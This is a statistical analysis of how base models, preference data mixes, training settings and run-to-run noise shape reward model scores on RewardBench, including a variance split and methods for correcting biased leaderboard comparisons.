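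The gain from supervised fine-tuning is far too large to be noise. The drop from DPO to the final stage is only 1.4 points, and two runs could differ by that much because of the random seed alone. Under Bradley–Terry, the Tulu checkpoints score 62.1, 58.6 and 58.8, so the drop after supervised fine-tuning appears again, but the last stage makes almost no difference.

The best checkpoint also depends on the recipe. The supervised fine-tuned Tulu checkpoint scores one point higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with regression but 6.6 points lower with Bradley–Terry. Malik and colleagues, who used different data and RewardBench 2, also found Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to be the best starting checkpoint in this lineage.

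The three Tulu checkpoints have the same pretraining, yet their regression scores differ by up to four points. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by only 3.3 points. Different post-training alone could produce a gap of that size, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen's pretraining makes better reward models.

### Guessing what was in the pretraining data

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to estimate its composition from the outside. They took a million documents from a public collection, 200,000 each from GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. For each document D, they computed the average log probability that a language model gives to the first N = 2,048 tokens (pieces of words):

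score(D) = (1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

A high score means the model predicts the text well, perhaps because it saw that text or similar text in training. The distributions of scores were most alike for Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, which suggests that successive Qwen generations share much of their data. When Ahrabian and colleagues added the average score for each of the five sources to the elastic net's features, its mean absolute error in predicting reward model scores fell from 3.2% to 1.7%. For comparison, predicting the average regression score for every model would give an error of 6.5 points.

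This gain in prediction is useful, but it shows little about the data. A language model can predict a document well because it was trained on it, because the text is repetitive, or because the model predicts text well in general. The study's reference model, Crystal, was trained on the entire collection exactly once, and its scores still differed between sources. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages are not strictly comparable.

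The scores could also act as family labels. To save compute, Ahrabian and colleagues measured the largest model in a family and reused its scores for smaller ones trained on the same amount of data, so all four Qwen 2.5 models have identical scores. Any advantage these models share, including better post-training, would appear in the elastic net as an effect of the data scores. This method therefore cannot show that more code or more books in pretraining raised a benchmark score, although pretraining does affect reward models in other ways, including the biases described in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

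### Newer and larger bases

The more recent comparisons cover far fewer base models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares five candidates for a reward model that scores scientific hypotheses, and chooses Qwen3-14B because Qwen3-32B was not substantially more accurate and needed more advanced hardware.

*BaseReward* (2025) compares base models that accept both images and text. The better family depended on the test. InternVL3 8B beat Qwen2.5-VL 7B by 84.0 to 75.8 on RewardBench, which contains only text, but Qwen won by 93.5 to 83.7 on MM-RLHF-Reward, a multimodal test.

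*Nemotron-Cascade* covers larger models and a newer generation. With the same Bradley–Terry recipe, Qwen 2.5 scored 92.0 at 7 billion parameters and 95.2 at 72 billion. Qwen3-14B, from the next generation, scored 91.7 in its non-thinking mode, compared with 93.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B. In thinking mode, in which Qwen 3 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, it scored 46.4, worse than guessing. *Nemotron-Cascade* tentatively attributes this to preference data that suited the mode badly. If that is right, a mismatch with the training recipe can make a base model look weaker than it is.

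The team attributes the remaining gap to Qwen 3's training, which it says focused more on maths and code than on human preferences, but the RewardBench scores don't fit that explanation well. Qwen3-14B trailed Qwen 2.5 14B by 2.1 points on the reasoning section, which covers maths and code, where it should at least have kept up. It trailed by about as much in ordinary chat, and the two were nearly level on harder chat.

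## How much of the score comes from the base model and how much from the preference data?

Ahrabian and colleagues varied the base model and kept the data fixed, so their results can't show which matters more, or whether a base that does well on one data set also does well on another. Malik and colleagues varied both, and their runs include every combination of five bases and three data mixes, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

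The three preference data mixes are Ai2's 270,000 Tulu pairs, Skywork's 80,000 pairs, and the two together. Four of the five base models descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's chat version and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage (RL). The fifth is Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each cell gives the RewardBench 2 score of the best run for that base model and mix.

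| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Mean | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 | 67.0 |

The combined mix gives the best score on every base. Llama Instruct is the best base on either source alone, but trails Qwen by half a point on the combined mix.

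### Splitting the variation

A two-way analysis of variance can divide the differences in this table between the base model and the data. Malik and colleagues did not publish one, so the shares below are a new calculation from their rounded averages. It treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + base effect + data effect + remainder

The base effect is the base model's mean score minus the overall mean, and the data effect is the preference mix's mean score minus the overall mean. The overall mean is 67.0. For Llama Instruct trained on the Tulu pairs, the base effect is +3.9 and the data effect is −2.8, which brings the total to 68.1. The actual score is 69.4, or 1.3 points higher. That difference combines chance with the interaction, which is whatever this pairing adds or loses beyond the two separate effects.

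Squaring the effects and adding them over all fifteen cells gives the size of each part. Each data effect applies to five cells and each base effect to three:

data = 5 × (2.83² + 0.47² + 3.29²) ≈ 95

base = 3 × (0.91² + 1.48² + 1.58² + 0.12² + 3.85²) ≈ 61

The squared distances of the fifteen scores from the overall mean add up to about 177, so the remaining 21 comes from the interaction. The preference data account for 54% of the variation, the base model for 34%, and the interaction for 12%.

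Squaring exaggerates the difference between the two factors. The mean scores of the three preference data mixes span 6.1 points, and those of the five base models span 5.4 points.

### Family or post-training?

Most of the base model's 34% share comes from Llama Instruct, which averages 70.9, while the other four bases average between 65.5 and 67.2. Without Llama Instruct, the base model's share falls to 5%.

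Llama Instruct also has the same pretrained ancestor as the three Tulu checkpoints. The four Llama descendants average 67.0 and Qwen averages 67.2, so the difference between families contributes less than 0.1 of the 61. Nearly all of the variation between bases in the overall score comes from post-training the same pretrained weights. A table that listed these models only by family would show Llama and Qwen as nearly equal and hide a gap of more than five points within Llama.

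When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the raw pretrained versions on the combined preference data, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 68.2, 3.3 points more than Llama 3.1 8B. The lead was only 0.5 points when they started from the chat versions, so Meta's chat training seems to have made up most of the difference. This comparison includes only one Qwen model, which is a small sample of the family.

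### The domains disagree

The same calculation gives very different shares for each of the six domains:

| Domain | Data | Base model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Focus | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Safety | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Ties | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Precise instruction following | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Maths | 0% | 67% | 33% |

In maths, the three mixes have almost identical means (63.2, 63.0 and 63.1), but the family does matter. Qwen averages 69.2 and the four Llama descendants average 61.6, a difference that accounts for 56% of the variation in maths scores. Malik and colleagues connect it to the strength of Qwen's chat models at maths. They also say that Qwen's reward models beat their 70-billion-parameter ones in this domain. That is true of Qwen with Skywork's pairs, alone or in the combined mix (71.6, against 69.9 for the best 70B model). With only the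 Tulu pairs, Qwen scored 64.5, below the 70B Tulu model's 65.6.

The choice of data can affect maths scores even when the data share is zero, because effects in opposite directions cancel in the means. Qwen scored 7.1 points higher with Skywork's pairs than with the Tulu pairs, but Tulu DPO scored 5.5 points lower. Some of this is probably chance, because the domain has only 183 questions, each worth 0.55 points.

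Focus is nearly the opposite case. Reward models average 73.7 with the Tulu pairs and 89.0 with Skywork's, and all five bases gain at least seven points from the switch. In factuality, the same switch lowers the average by 10.9 points. The two effects mostly cancel in the overall score, where Skywork's pairs lead by only 2.4 points. The combined mix keeps most of both advantages, with 86.3 in focus and 74.8 in factuality, which largely explains why it scores highest overall on every base.

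Extra training on a single source does not close the gap with the combined mix, which is larger and so provides more examples per pass. On Tulu SFT, three passes over Skywork's pairs (240,000 examples) gave 66.1 and two passes over the Tulu pairs (540,000 examples) gave 63.5, while one pass over the combined mix (350,000 examples) gave 67.9. For this base at least, the variety of the pairs seems to matter more than the amount of training.

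### A reversal between Tulu and Qwen

When trained on Skywork's pairs alone, Tulu SFT scores 66.7 and Qwen Instruct scores 64.5. Adding the Tulu pairs reverses the order, with Qwen Instruct at 73.3 and Tulu SFT at 68.2. A developer who chose the better base using only Skywork's data, and then added the Tulu pairs, would end up with the base that scores about five points lower.

Nearly all of that five-point deficit comes from the ties domain, which has 102 questions. With the combined mix, Qwen scores 87.6 there and Tulu SFT scores 60.6. This 27-point gap accounts for 4.5 points of Qwen's 5.1-point overall lead. The other five domains together contribute only 0.6 points, because Qwen's large gains in maths are offset by losses in safety and focus. Leaving out ties reduces the interaction's share of the overall variation from 12% to 7%.

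Qwen's result on ties is odd. The same base scored 62.4 with the Tulu pairs and 56.0 with Skywork's, so the combined mix beat the better of the two datasets by 25 points. None of the other four bases gained more than eight points this way. The raw Qwen model also did fairly well on ties with the combined mix, at 71.1, so Qwen may suit this mix. We would need to repeat the run with the 25-point gain several times to be confident.

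### Learning rate and number of passes

The grid shows the best run in each cell, and the runs behind a cell can differ more than the cells do. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu SFT on the Tulu pairs with three learning rates, for one, two and three passes over the data (epochs):

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
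| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

With the same base and the same data, these scores span 13.7 points, from 49.8 to 63.5, which is more than the 11.3 points across all fifteen cells of the grid. Few developers would keep the run that scored 49.8, but in this table the best number of epochs also depends on the learning rate. A second epoch raises the score by about three points at the two lower rates and lowers it by almost three at the highest.

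Many developers routinely train for only one epoch. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that Bradley–Terry models overfitted when trained for longer, with much higher validation loss and worse RewardBench scores, and *RLBFF* (2025) cites this as its reason for using one epoch. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the 80,000 pairs, used two. Malik and colleagues' experiments included eighteen pairings of base model and data (the fifteen in the grid and three with larger models), and in eight of them the best model had trained for two epochs. Applying the one-epoch rule to every base hurts some bases much more than others.

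The Allen Institute for AI has released many of the individual runs, which show how large this effect can be. The scores below are for the combined mix and come from its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* and *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*. The Instruct score for a learning rate of 0.000003 and one epoch is the mean of three runs.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Raw Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gap |
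|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 53.4 | 70.4 | 17.0 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.000003 | 1 | 61.0 | 72.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.000003 | 2 | 64.9 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 58.2 | 67.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.00002 | 2 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 6.1 |

Chat training adds 6 to 17 points, depending on the settings. At the lowest learning rate, a second epoch adds 7.7 points to the raw model but only 2.0 to the chat model, apparently because the raw model has more to learn and needs more training. Comparing the two at the same settings, which seems fair, could therefore make the base model look more than twice as important as comparing their best runs would.

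### Luck and the number of tries

Scores also vary between runs with the same listed settings. Three runs of Llama Instruct on the Tulu pairs, at a learning rate of 0.000003 for one epoch, scored 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7. The grid shows the 69.4 run. Three runs on the combined mix at the same settings scored 72.8, 71.9 and 71.7, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists a pair of runs at 76.1 and 75.7. The pooled standard deviation within these three groups is about 1.2 points, somewhat more than the 0.8 that Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured on Gemma 2.

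With that much noise, the 12% for the interaction is hard to interpret. In a grid of five bases and three mixes, the interaction has (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 independent components. If each cell were a single run, chance would add about 1.2² ≈ 1.5 to the sum of squares for each component, or about 12 of the interaction's total of 21. The best of several runs varies less than a single run, so chance probably contributed less than that. The same noise would add about 3 to the 95 for data and 6 to the 61 for the base model, so it accounts for little of either effect.

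The number of runs also differs between cells of the grid. For Llama Instruct, Allen Institute for AI lists ten runs on the combined mix, six on the Tulu pairs and two on Skywork's. The extra runs favour the combined mix, since they allow better settings and more chances of a lucky seed, but they don't account for its advantage on this base. Luck helped the Tulu pairs as well. At a learning rate of 0.000003 and one epoch, the combined mix leads the Tulu pairs by 4.6 points on average, compared with 3.4 in the grid.

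Skywork's lead over the Tulu pairs is less stable. On Llama Instruct, the lead is 1.1 points in the grid, 3.0 points after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003 (against the mean of the three Tulu runs), and 0.2 points at a learning rate of 0.000001.

### Other bases, other shares

Even with perfect measurements, the 54% and 34% shares would apply only to these five base models and three data mixes. If the combined mix is removed, leaving only the Tulu pairs and the Skywork pairs to compare, the base model's share rises to 75% and the data's share falls to 20%. Much of the data's apparent importance therefore came from the benefit of using both sources. If Llama Instruct is removed instead, the data's share rises to 81%.

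Different choices of base model or preference data could easily shift the split further. Malik and colleagues also made some deliberately bad reward models by training Tulu SFT on Tulu pairs with flipped labels, and three of these scored between 6.1 and 42.0. If the grid included a column of such scores, preference data would explain nearly all the variation. Adding a very small or very old base model would make the choice of base explain nearly all of it instead.

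An earlier pair of comparisons from Nvidia has this problem. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a Llama 3 70B reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 data set scored 88.8 on the first RewardBench, more than 9.7 points above the same base trained on any of three older public data sets. Training Nvidia's own 340-billion-parameter base on the HelpSteer2 data raised the score by 3.2 points, to 92.0. The data look three times as important as the base model here, but some of the data sets were already dated, and both bases were strong. The comparison also lacks the larger base trained on the older data, so it cannot show whether the effect of the data depends on the base.

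Differences in points are more useful than shares because they don't change when a row is added to the table. Adding the Tulu pairs to Skywork's data raised the score by 1.5 points on Tulu SFT, 2.3 on Llama Instruct, 2.7 on Tulu DPO, 3.5 on Tulu RL and 8.8 on Qwen. A developer who already has Skywork's data can expect the Tulu pairs to add a few points, and may want to rerun the Qwen experiment because its gain is so much larger than the others.

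### Do the later post-training stages hurt?

Ahrabian and colleagues found a four-point drop between the SFT checkpoint and the final one, and they suggest that the later alignment steps slightly degrade a model's other abilities. The drop almost disappears in the grid's three Tulu rows, where the checkpoints average 66.1, 65.6 and 65.5. SFT leads by 0.7 to 1.5 points on either source alone and trails by 0.5 on the combined mix, and all of these differences are small enough to be due to luck. The SFT checkpoint may also have had more chances to produce a good run, because most of the early tuning used it.

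Both teams can be right, because they measured different things. Almost half of the drop that Ahrabian and colleagues found was in the reasoning section, which mostly tests code. RewardBench 2 has a maths domain but no code domain, so it could miss much of that drop. The missing code domain can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because scores on harder chat also fell.

The amount of training data is probably a larger part of the explanation. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so pairs must rely heavily on what its base can already do. With 80,000 to 350,000 pairs, training has more opportunity to repair whatever DPO weakened. The grid fits this loosely. The SFT checkpoint leads the final one by 1.5 points with 80,000 pairs and by 1.0 with 270,000, but trails it by 0.5 with 350,000. However, those mixes differ in content as well as size, and the changes are no larger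 than the noise. The difference in loss function is a less likely cause, because Ahrabian and colleagues also found the drop after SFT in their Bradley–Terry runs.

In the same rows, Malik and colleagues see most domains improve on the combined mix from the SFT checkpoint to the later two, while safety falls from 89.8 to 86.0 and 86.4. They take this as a sign that particular abilities carry over from the base to the reward model. But safety doesn't fall below its SFT score on either of the other two datasets. With Skywork's pairs alone, it is 88.0 after SFT, 90.4 after DPO and 89.3 after the final stage, and with the Tulu pairs it rises slightly at each step. The maths scores of reward models built on Qwen are much better evidence for their claim.

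The grid also gives some idea of what a base retains from preference training. The DPO checkpoint had already trained on the Tulu preferences, which help most in factuality. If that training carried over, a reward model built on this checkpoint with only Skywork's pairs should score higher in factuality than one built on the SFT checkpoint with the same pairs. The two scored 63.2 and 62.9. With the Tulu pairs included in reward training, they scored 75.2 and 73.3. The Tulu preferences seem to have helped the reward model only when it trained on them directly.

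## Can a leaderboard average point the wrong way, and can statistics correct it?

In Malik and colleagues' grid, every base model appears once with every preference mix, so comparing the mixes by their plain averages is fair. A public leaderboard contains whatever developers chose to submit, and if the mixes are spread unevenly enough across base models, the average can favour the mix that does worse on every base. This is Simpson's paradox, which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* as a conflict between comparing two candidates case by case and comparing their aggregated performance.

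### A reversal built from published scores

The next table is based on a constructed leaderboard with ten imaginary entries for each mix. Each entry gets the score that Malik and colleagues published for its base and mix.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Average of ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork pairs | 70.5 (4 entries) | 64.5 (6 entries) | 66.9 |
| Tulu pairs | 69.4 (6 entries) | 63.7 (4 entries) | 67.1 |

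Skywork's pairs lead by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.8 points on Qwen but trail by 0.2 points overall, because more of their entries use Qwen, the weaker base. The imbalance is mild enough that moving one Skywork entry from Qwen to Llama would put Skywork ahead overall, 67.5 to 67.1.

Both leads are about the same size as the noise between training runs, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about which mix is better.

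### How large is the distortion?

Let p be Llama's share of the Skywork entries and q its share of the Tulu entries. Write S for a score with Skywork's pairs and T for a score with the Tulu pairs. The gap between the two averages is

[p·S(Llama) + (1 − p)·S(Qwen)] − [q·T(Llama) + (1 − q)·T(Qwen)]

Now add and subtract the average that the Tulu pairs would have had with Skywork's mixture of bases, p·T(Llama) + (1 − p)·T(Qwen). The gap splits into two parts:

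gap = average lead within families + (p − q) × family gap

The first part weights each family's lead by its share of the Skywork entries, which gives 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.92. The second part is the bias, which equals the family gap times the difference in family share. The family gap is Llama's lead over Qwen with the Tulu pairs, or 5.7 points, so the bias is (0.4 − 0.6) × 5.7 = −1.14. The two parts add up to −0.22.

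With these definitions the formula is exact for any two families. People often use one round figure for the family gap, which is exact only if the design adds the same number of points on both. Llama leads Qwen by 5.7 points with the Tulu pairs and by 6.0 with Skywork's, so using either gap gives nearly the same result. With the combined mix Llama trails by half a point, and using that gap instead would change the result a great deal. Treating the first part as a causal effect also requires that entries with the same base differ only in their data. With more than two families, the bias is the sum over families of the difference in share times the family's score under the old design.

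The bias disappears if both designs have the same family shares, or if the families score equally. If one design leads by about one point and the families differ by about six, a difference in shares of one sixth is enough to cancel the lead in the averages. Real differences in shares can be much larger. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Llama's share is two thirds among the scalar models and zero among the identifiable open generative systems, so every three points of difference between Llama and Qwen would shift the comparison by about two points.

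### When no imbalance can reverse the order

The combined mix scores 72.8 on Llama and 73.3 on Qwen, while the Tulu pairs alone score 69.4 and 63.7. An average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it, so the combined mix must average at least 72.8 and the Tulu pairs at most 69.4. The combined mix therefore leads by at least 3.4 points, regardless of how much of each average comes from Llama or Qwen.

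Its lead can't exceed 9.6 points either. Those two limits are its leads on Llama and on Qwen, so a lopsided leaderboard could overstate or understate the average benefit, but the lead it shows would still fall within that range.

The guarantee covers only the bases in the calculation. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, the combined mix scores 68.2, below the 69.4 that the Tulu pairs reach on Llama Instruct. A leaderboard with both bases could therefore show a reversal, but only if the imbalance were extreme. Even if every combined-mix entry used Tulu SFT, about 80% of the Tulu-pair entries would have to use Llama Instruct. This check is a sensible first step because it needs only a few published scores and no statistical model.

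### Comparing entries on the same base

The simplest correction is to compare only entries that started from the same checkpoint. A few such pairs exist among the leading entries on RewardBench 2. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka starts from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, itself a finished reward model, and predicts 19 quantiles for each of the five attributes in HelpSteer2. The resulting model scores 76.7, compared with 75.3 for its starting point. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B adds attribute predictions with a measure of uncertainty to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and scores 73.9 compared with 73.1.

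The extra stage therefore added 1.4 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama. Comparing Dorka's model with the Llama-based Skywork model would have suggested a gain of 3.6 points. Even the matched pairs can't separate the effect of the new output layers from that of the HelpSteer2 ratings, because the extra stage introduced both.

Differences between less closely matched models are harder to explain. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1, and Ai2's reward model built on the same chat version of Llama scores 72.8. The base can't account for that 11.3-point difference, but the data, training settings and developer all differ. The same problem affects comparisons of families that hold the data fixed. Skywork trained reward models from Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 80,000 preference pairs. The Gemma-based model scored 2.7 points higher, but it also has more than three times as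 many parameters.

Pairing fails completely without overlap. It also discards every entry without a partner, which on a short leaderboard may be most of them.

### Fixed effects and mixed-effects models

A regression with family fixed effects uses all the entries at once. It gives each family its own level and estimates one common effect τ for the design:

score = level of the family + τ × design + error

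Here the variable design is 1 for entries with the new design and 0 for entries with the old one. On the constructed leaderboard, τ is 0.95, so the regression recovers Skywork's lead.

The estimate is a weighted average of the leads within families. A family with n entries, of which a share s use the new design, has weight n·s·(1 − s). On the constructed leaderboard, Llama and Qwen each have weight 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A family whose entries all use the same design has weight zero, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

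When the effect differs between families, these weights can make the regression estimate differ from the plain average. In a comparison of the combined mix with the Tulu pairs, each family has ten entries, split five and five for Llama and nine and one for Qwen. The gain is 3.4 points for Llama, with a weight of 2.5, and 9.6 points for Qwen, with a weight of 0.9. The regression estimate is therefore 5.0 points, while the plain average of the two gains is 6.5.

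Fixed effects also assume that the label captures what matters about the base. "Llama" is too coarse, because Malik and colleagues' grid shows a gap of more than five points within that family. Grouping by exact checkpoint is safer but leaves fewer groups that contain both designs.

A mixed-effects model treats the family levels as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread. It uses comparisons between families as well as within them. On the constructed leaderboard, the comparison between families is misleading. Llama averages 69.8 with 40% of its entries using Skywork's pairs, and Qwen averages 64.2 with 60%. A straight line through those two points implies that switching entirely to Skywork's pairs lowers the average by 28 points.

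The model reduces the weight of that comparison by the factor

σ² / (σ² + n·σ_f²)

where σ is the noise between entries in a family, σ_f is the spread between families and n is the number of entries per family. With noise of 1.2 points and the spread that Llama and Qwen show here, the factor is below 0.01 and the estimate is 0.94, almost the same as with fixed effects. The danger is greater with fewer entries per family or noisier scores. If the model mistakenly put the spread at zero, it would return the pooled answer of −0.22.

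Estimating the spread between families requires many families. With two, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 130 points, and with five it still runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard model also assumes that a family's level is unrelated to how many of its users chose the design, and confounding violates that assumption. The model's main advantage is that, with enough families, it can let the design's effect vary by family and estimate how much it varies.

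### Subtracting the base model's own score

Another correction is to subtract the base model's score as a prompted judge from the finished reward model's score. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Skill-RM gains 3.9 points over its base, Qwen3.5-27B, and RewardAgent gains 0.9. Those two systems share a base, so subtraction doesn't change the difference between them. It would be more useful for comparing systems on different bases, where pairing isn't possible.

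Subtracting a base model's score as a judge from its score as a reward model works across bases only if each extra point as a judge becomes one extra point as a reward model. Suppose one base scores 70 as a judge and another scores 50, but only half of that 20-point advantage carries over, so the same recipe turns them into reward models that score 75 and 65. The gains are 5 and 15 points, which makes the recipe look three times as good on the weaker base. The advantage is likely to carry over only partly to scalar reward models, because training replaces the output layer that the judge used. Strong judges also have less room to improve, and a raw pretrained model may fail as a judge simply because it doesn't follow the instructions.

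The judge's score also depends on how it is prompted. Malik and colleagues tested each generative model in two ways. The model either picked the best of four responses or rated each one separately from 1 to 10. Ties for the top rating earned partial credit, because judges often gave several responses the same number. They reported the better result for each model, which favors the judge, so subtracting its score from a reward model's would slightly understate what reward training added.

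A regression can estimate how much of the judge's score carries over, so we don't have to assume that all of it does. The regression requires reward models built on many bases, with judge scores all measured the same way.

### How strong would an unmeasured difference have to be?

None of these methods can adjust for something nobody recorded, such as how carefully each developer tuned. But the bias formula can still show how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain a lead. If careful tuning adds g points, and the share of carefully tuned entries differs by d between two designs, the bias is g × d. This bias could explain all of an L-point lead only if d were at least L / g.

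Two possible values for g come from Malik and colleagues' runs on Tulu SFT with the Tulu pairs, where tuning alone moved the score by up to 13.7 points, or by up to 6.3 at the two lower learning rates. The next table applies both figures to leads averaged over Llama and Qwen.

| Lead to explain away | Difference in share needed if tuning is worth 6.3 points | If tuning is worth 13.7 points |
|---|---|---|
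| Skywork pairs over Tulu pairs, 0.95 points | 15 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Combined mix over Tulu pairs, 6.5 points | more than 100, so impossible | 47 percentage points |

On a leaderboard where developers did their own tuning, differences in tuning could easily explain a one-point lead. They could explain the combined mix's lead only if nearly half of its rivals had training settings as bad as the worst in the sweep, and few developers would publish such a model. The weak point in this argument is the choice of g, which comes from one base and one data set. Several hidden differences can also add up, and careful developers probably have better data as well as better settings.

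### Entries that share an ancestor

Standard errors usually assume that entries are independent, but reward models inherit weights and data from each other. At least twelve of the 21 leading entries on RewardBench 2 depend on Skywork's weights or data. Seven are Skywork's own, and two others, Dorka's model and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, start from Skywork's weights. *INF Outcome Reward Model* describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a version of Skywork's 80,000 pairs, to which its developers added GPT-4o's estimate of how much better each chosen answer was. Ai2's two entries used Skywork's pairs along with the Tulu pairs. A flaw or a lucky choice in Skywork's pairs could affect many of these entries at once.

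The choice of independent unit can decide whether a result looks established. In Malik and colleagues' grid, Skywork's pairs beat the Tulu pairs on all five bases, by 3.2, 4.0, 2.7, 0.8 and 1.1 points. Here are the average lead and its 95% interval for three ways of counting:

| Independent unit | Number | Average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| each starting checkpoint | 5 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
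| each post-training line (Tulu 3, Llama Instruct, Qwen Instruct) | 3 | 1.7 | −1.7 to 5.1 |
| each pretrained model (Llama, Qwen) | 2 | 1.8 | −10.6 to 14.2 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and it is the right one for claims about these five checkpoints or others very like them. For a claim about an unfamiliar family, the interval in the last row is more appropriate, but two families are too few to support much of a conclusion.

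Larger leaderboards have the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, to 591 by using clustering and some subjective criteria to remove redundant ones. Pruning reduces double counting but loses useful comparisons between closely related models. Researchers can instead keep all the entries and compute standard errors by group, but those errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups.

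### Entries that never appear

The fifteen runs in the grid also show what happens when a leaderboard includes only high scores. With a cutoff of 68, seven runs would remain: all five with the combined mix, one with Skywork's pairs (70.5) and one with the Tulu pairs (69.4). The combined mix would average 70.3 and seem slightly worse than Skywork's pairs alone. In the full grid, the combined mix beats Skywork's pairs on every base, by almost four points on average.

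The cutoff causes this because a run with a weaker data mix can pass it only on a strong base. Both of the surviving single-source runs use Llama Instruct, so the selection creates a link between data and base that the full grid doesn't have. Comparing runs on the same checkpoint ranks the mixes correctly here, but only Llama Instruct still has more than one mix. The better mix leads there by 2.3 points, which is less than its average lead over all five bases.

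Developers also choose which results to submit. Someone who adds an output layer to a reward model and finds that the score drops has little reason to release the result. If such an addition had no effect, and scores varied between runs by the 1.2 points seen in Ai2's repeated runs, the positive differences would average about 1.4 points, as much as Dorka's model gained. This doesn't refute the gain, because an extra stage on fixed starting weights is probably less noisy than a full training run, but it makes two small published gains weaker evidence than they seem.

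Regression on the surviving entries cannot reliably recover the missing ones without assumptions about why they are missing, so a full list of runs, including the bad ones, helps much more.

### What published adjustments control for

Researchers have developed family adjustments for leaderboards of ordinary language models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict performance from public models without training new ones. They collected 77 pretrained models from 21 families and found that three combinations of standard benchmark scores explained about 97% of the variation. They treat these combinations as a model's capabilities S, and relate them to its training compute C by

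S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

Both θ and ν carry the family label f, so each family has its own starting level and its own rate of turning compute into capability. The second step, from capability to performance on a harder task, has no family label, so two models with equal capabilities are assumed to perform equally well on that task, whatever their family.

The same idea could extend to reward models by comparing designs whose bases have equal measured capability, even across families that share no designs. This would fail if the capability measures missed something that matters for reward training, and they probably do. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, ordinary benchmarks separated weak bases from strong ones but identified the best ones poorly. Ruan and colleagues also left instruction-tuned models out of their main analysis to avoid the complexities of that training, but most reward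 models start from such models.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, use a more economical version. They assume that a few skills determine scores on twelve benchmarks and model each skill as

skill = α_family + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only α differs between families, so one model is enough to place a new family. This works like a fixed effect for each skill, with adjustment for size and training data.

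The formula is meant for prediction and can't isolate the effect of a design choice. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that α absorbs all the hidden factors specific to a family, including data quality and post-training. If every model in a family used the same recipe, α would also include the recipe's effect.

The shared slopes are also doubtful for reward models. With Skywork's V2 recipe, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds 2.9 points on Qwen 3. Going from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B adds 9.4 points, more than twice the gain per doubling in size. A common slope fits these results badly, though they are single runs and the two Llama models are from different releases.

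Sloth and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) both treat a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. The latter uses Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as its example. For reward models, this is clearly better than giving both versions the same label. When Maia Polo and colleagues predict scores for a base family, they also leave its instruction-tuned version out of the training data, and vice versa.

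Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) give the most direct treatment of the base model as a confounder in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They started with 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's base model column usually names another fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained ancestor, so they used other columns to work out the ancestry of 3,360 models.

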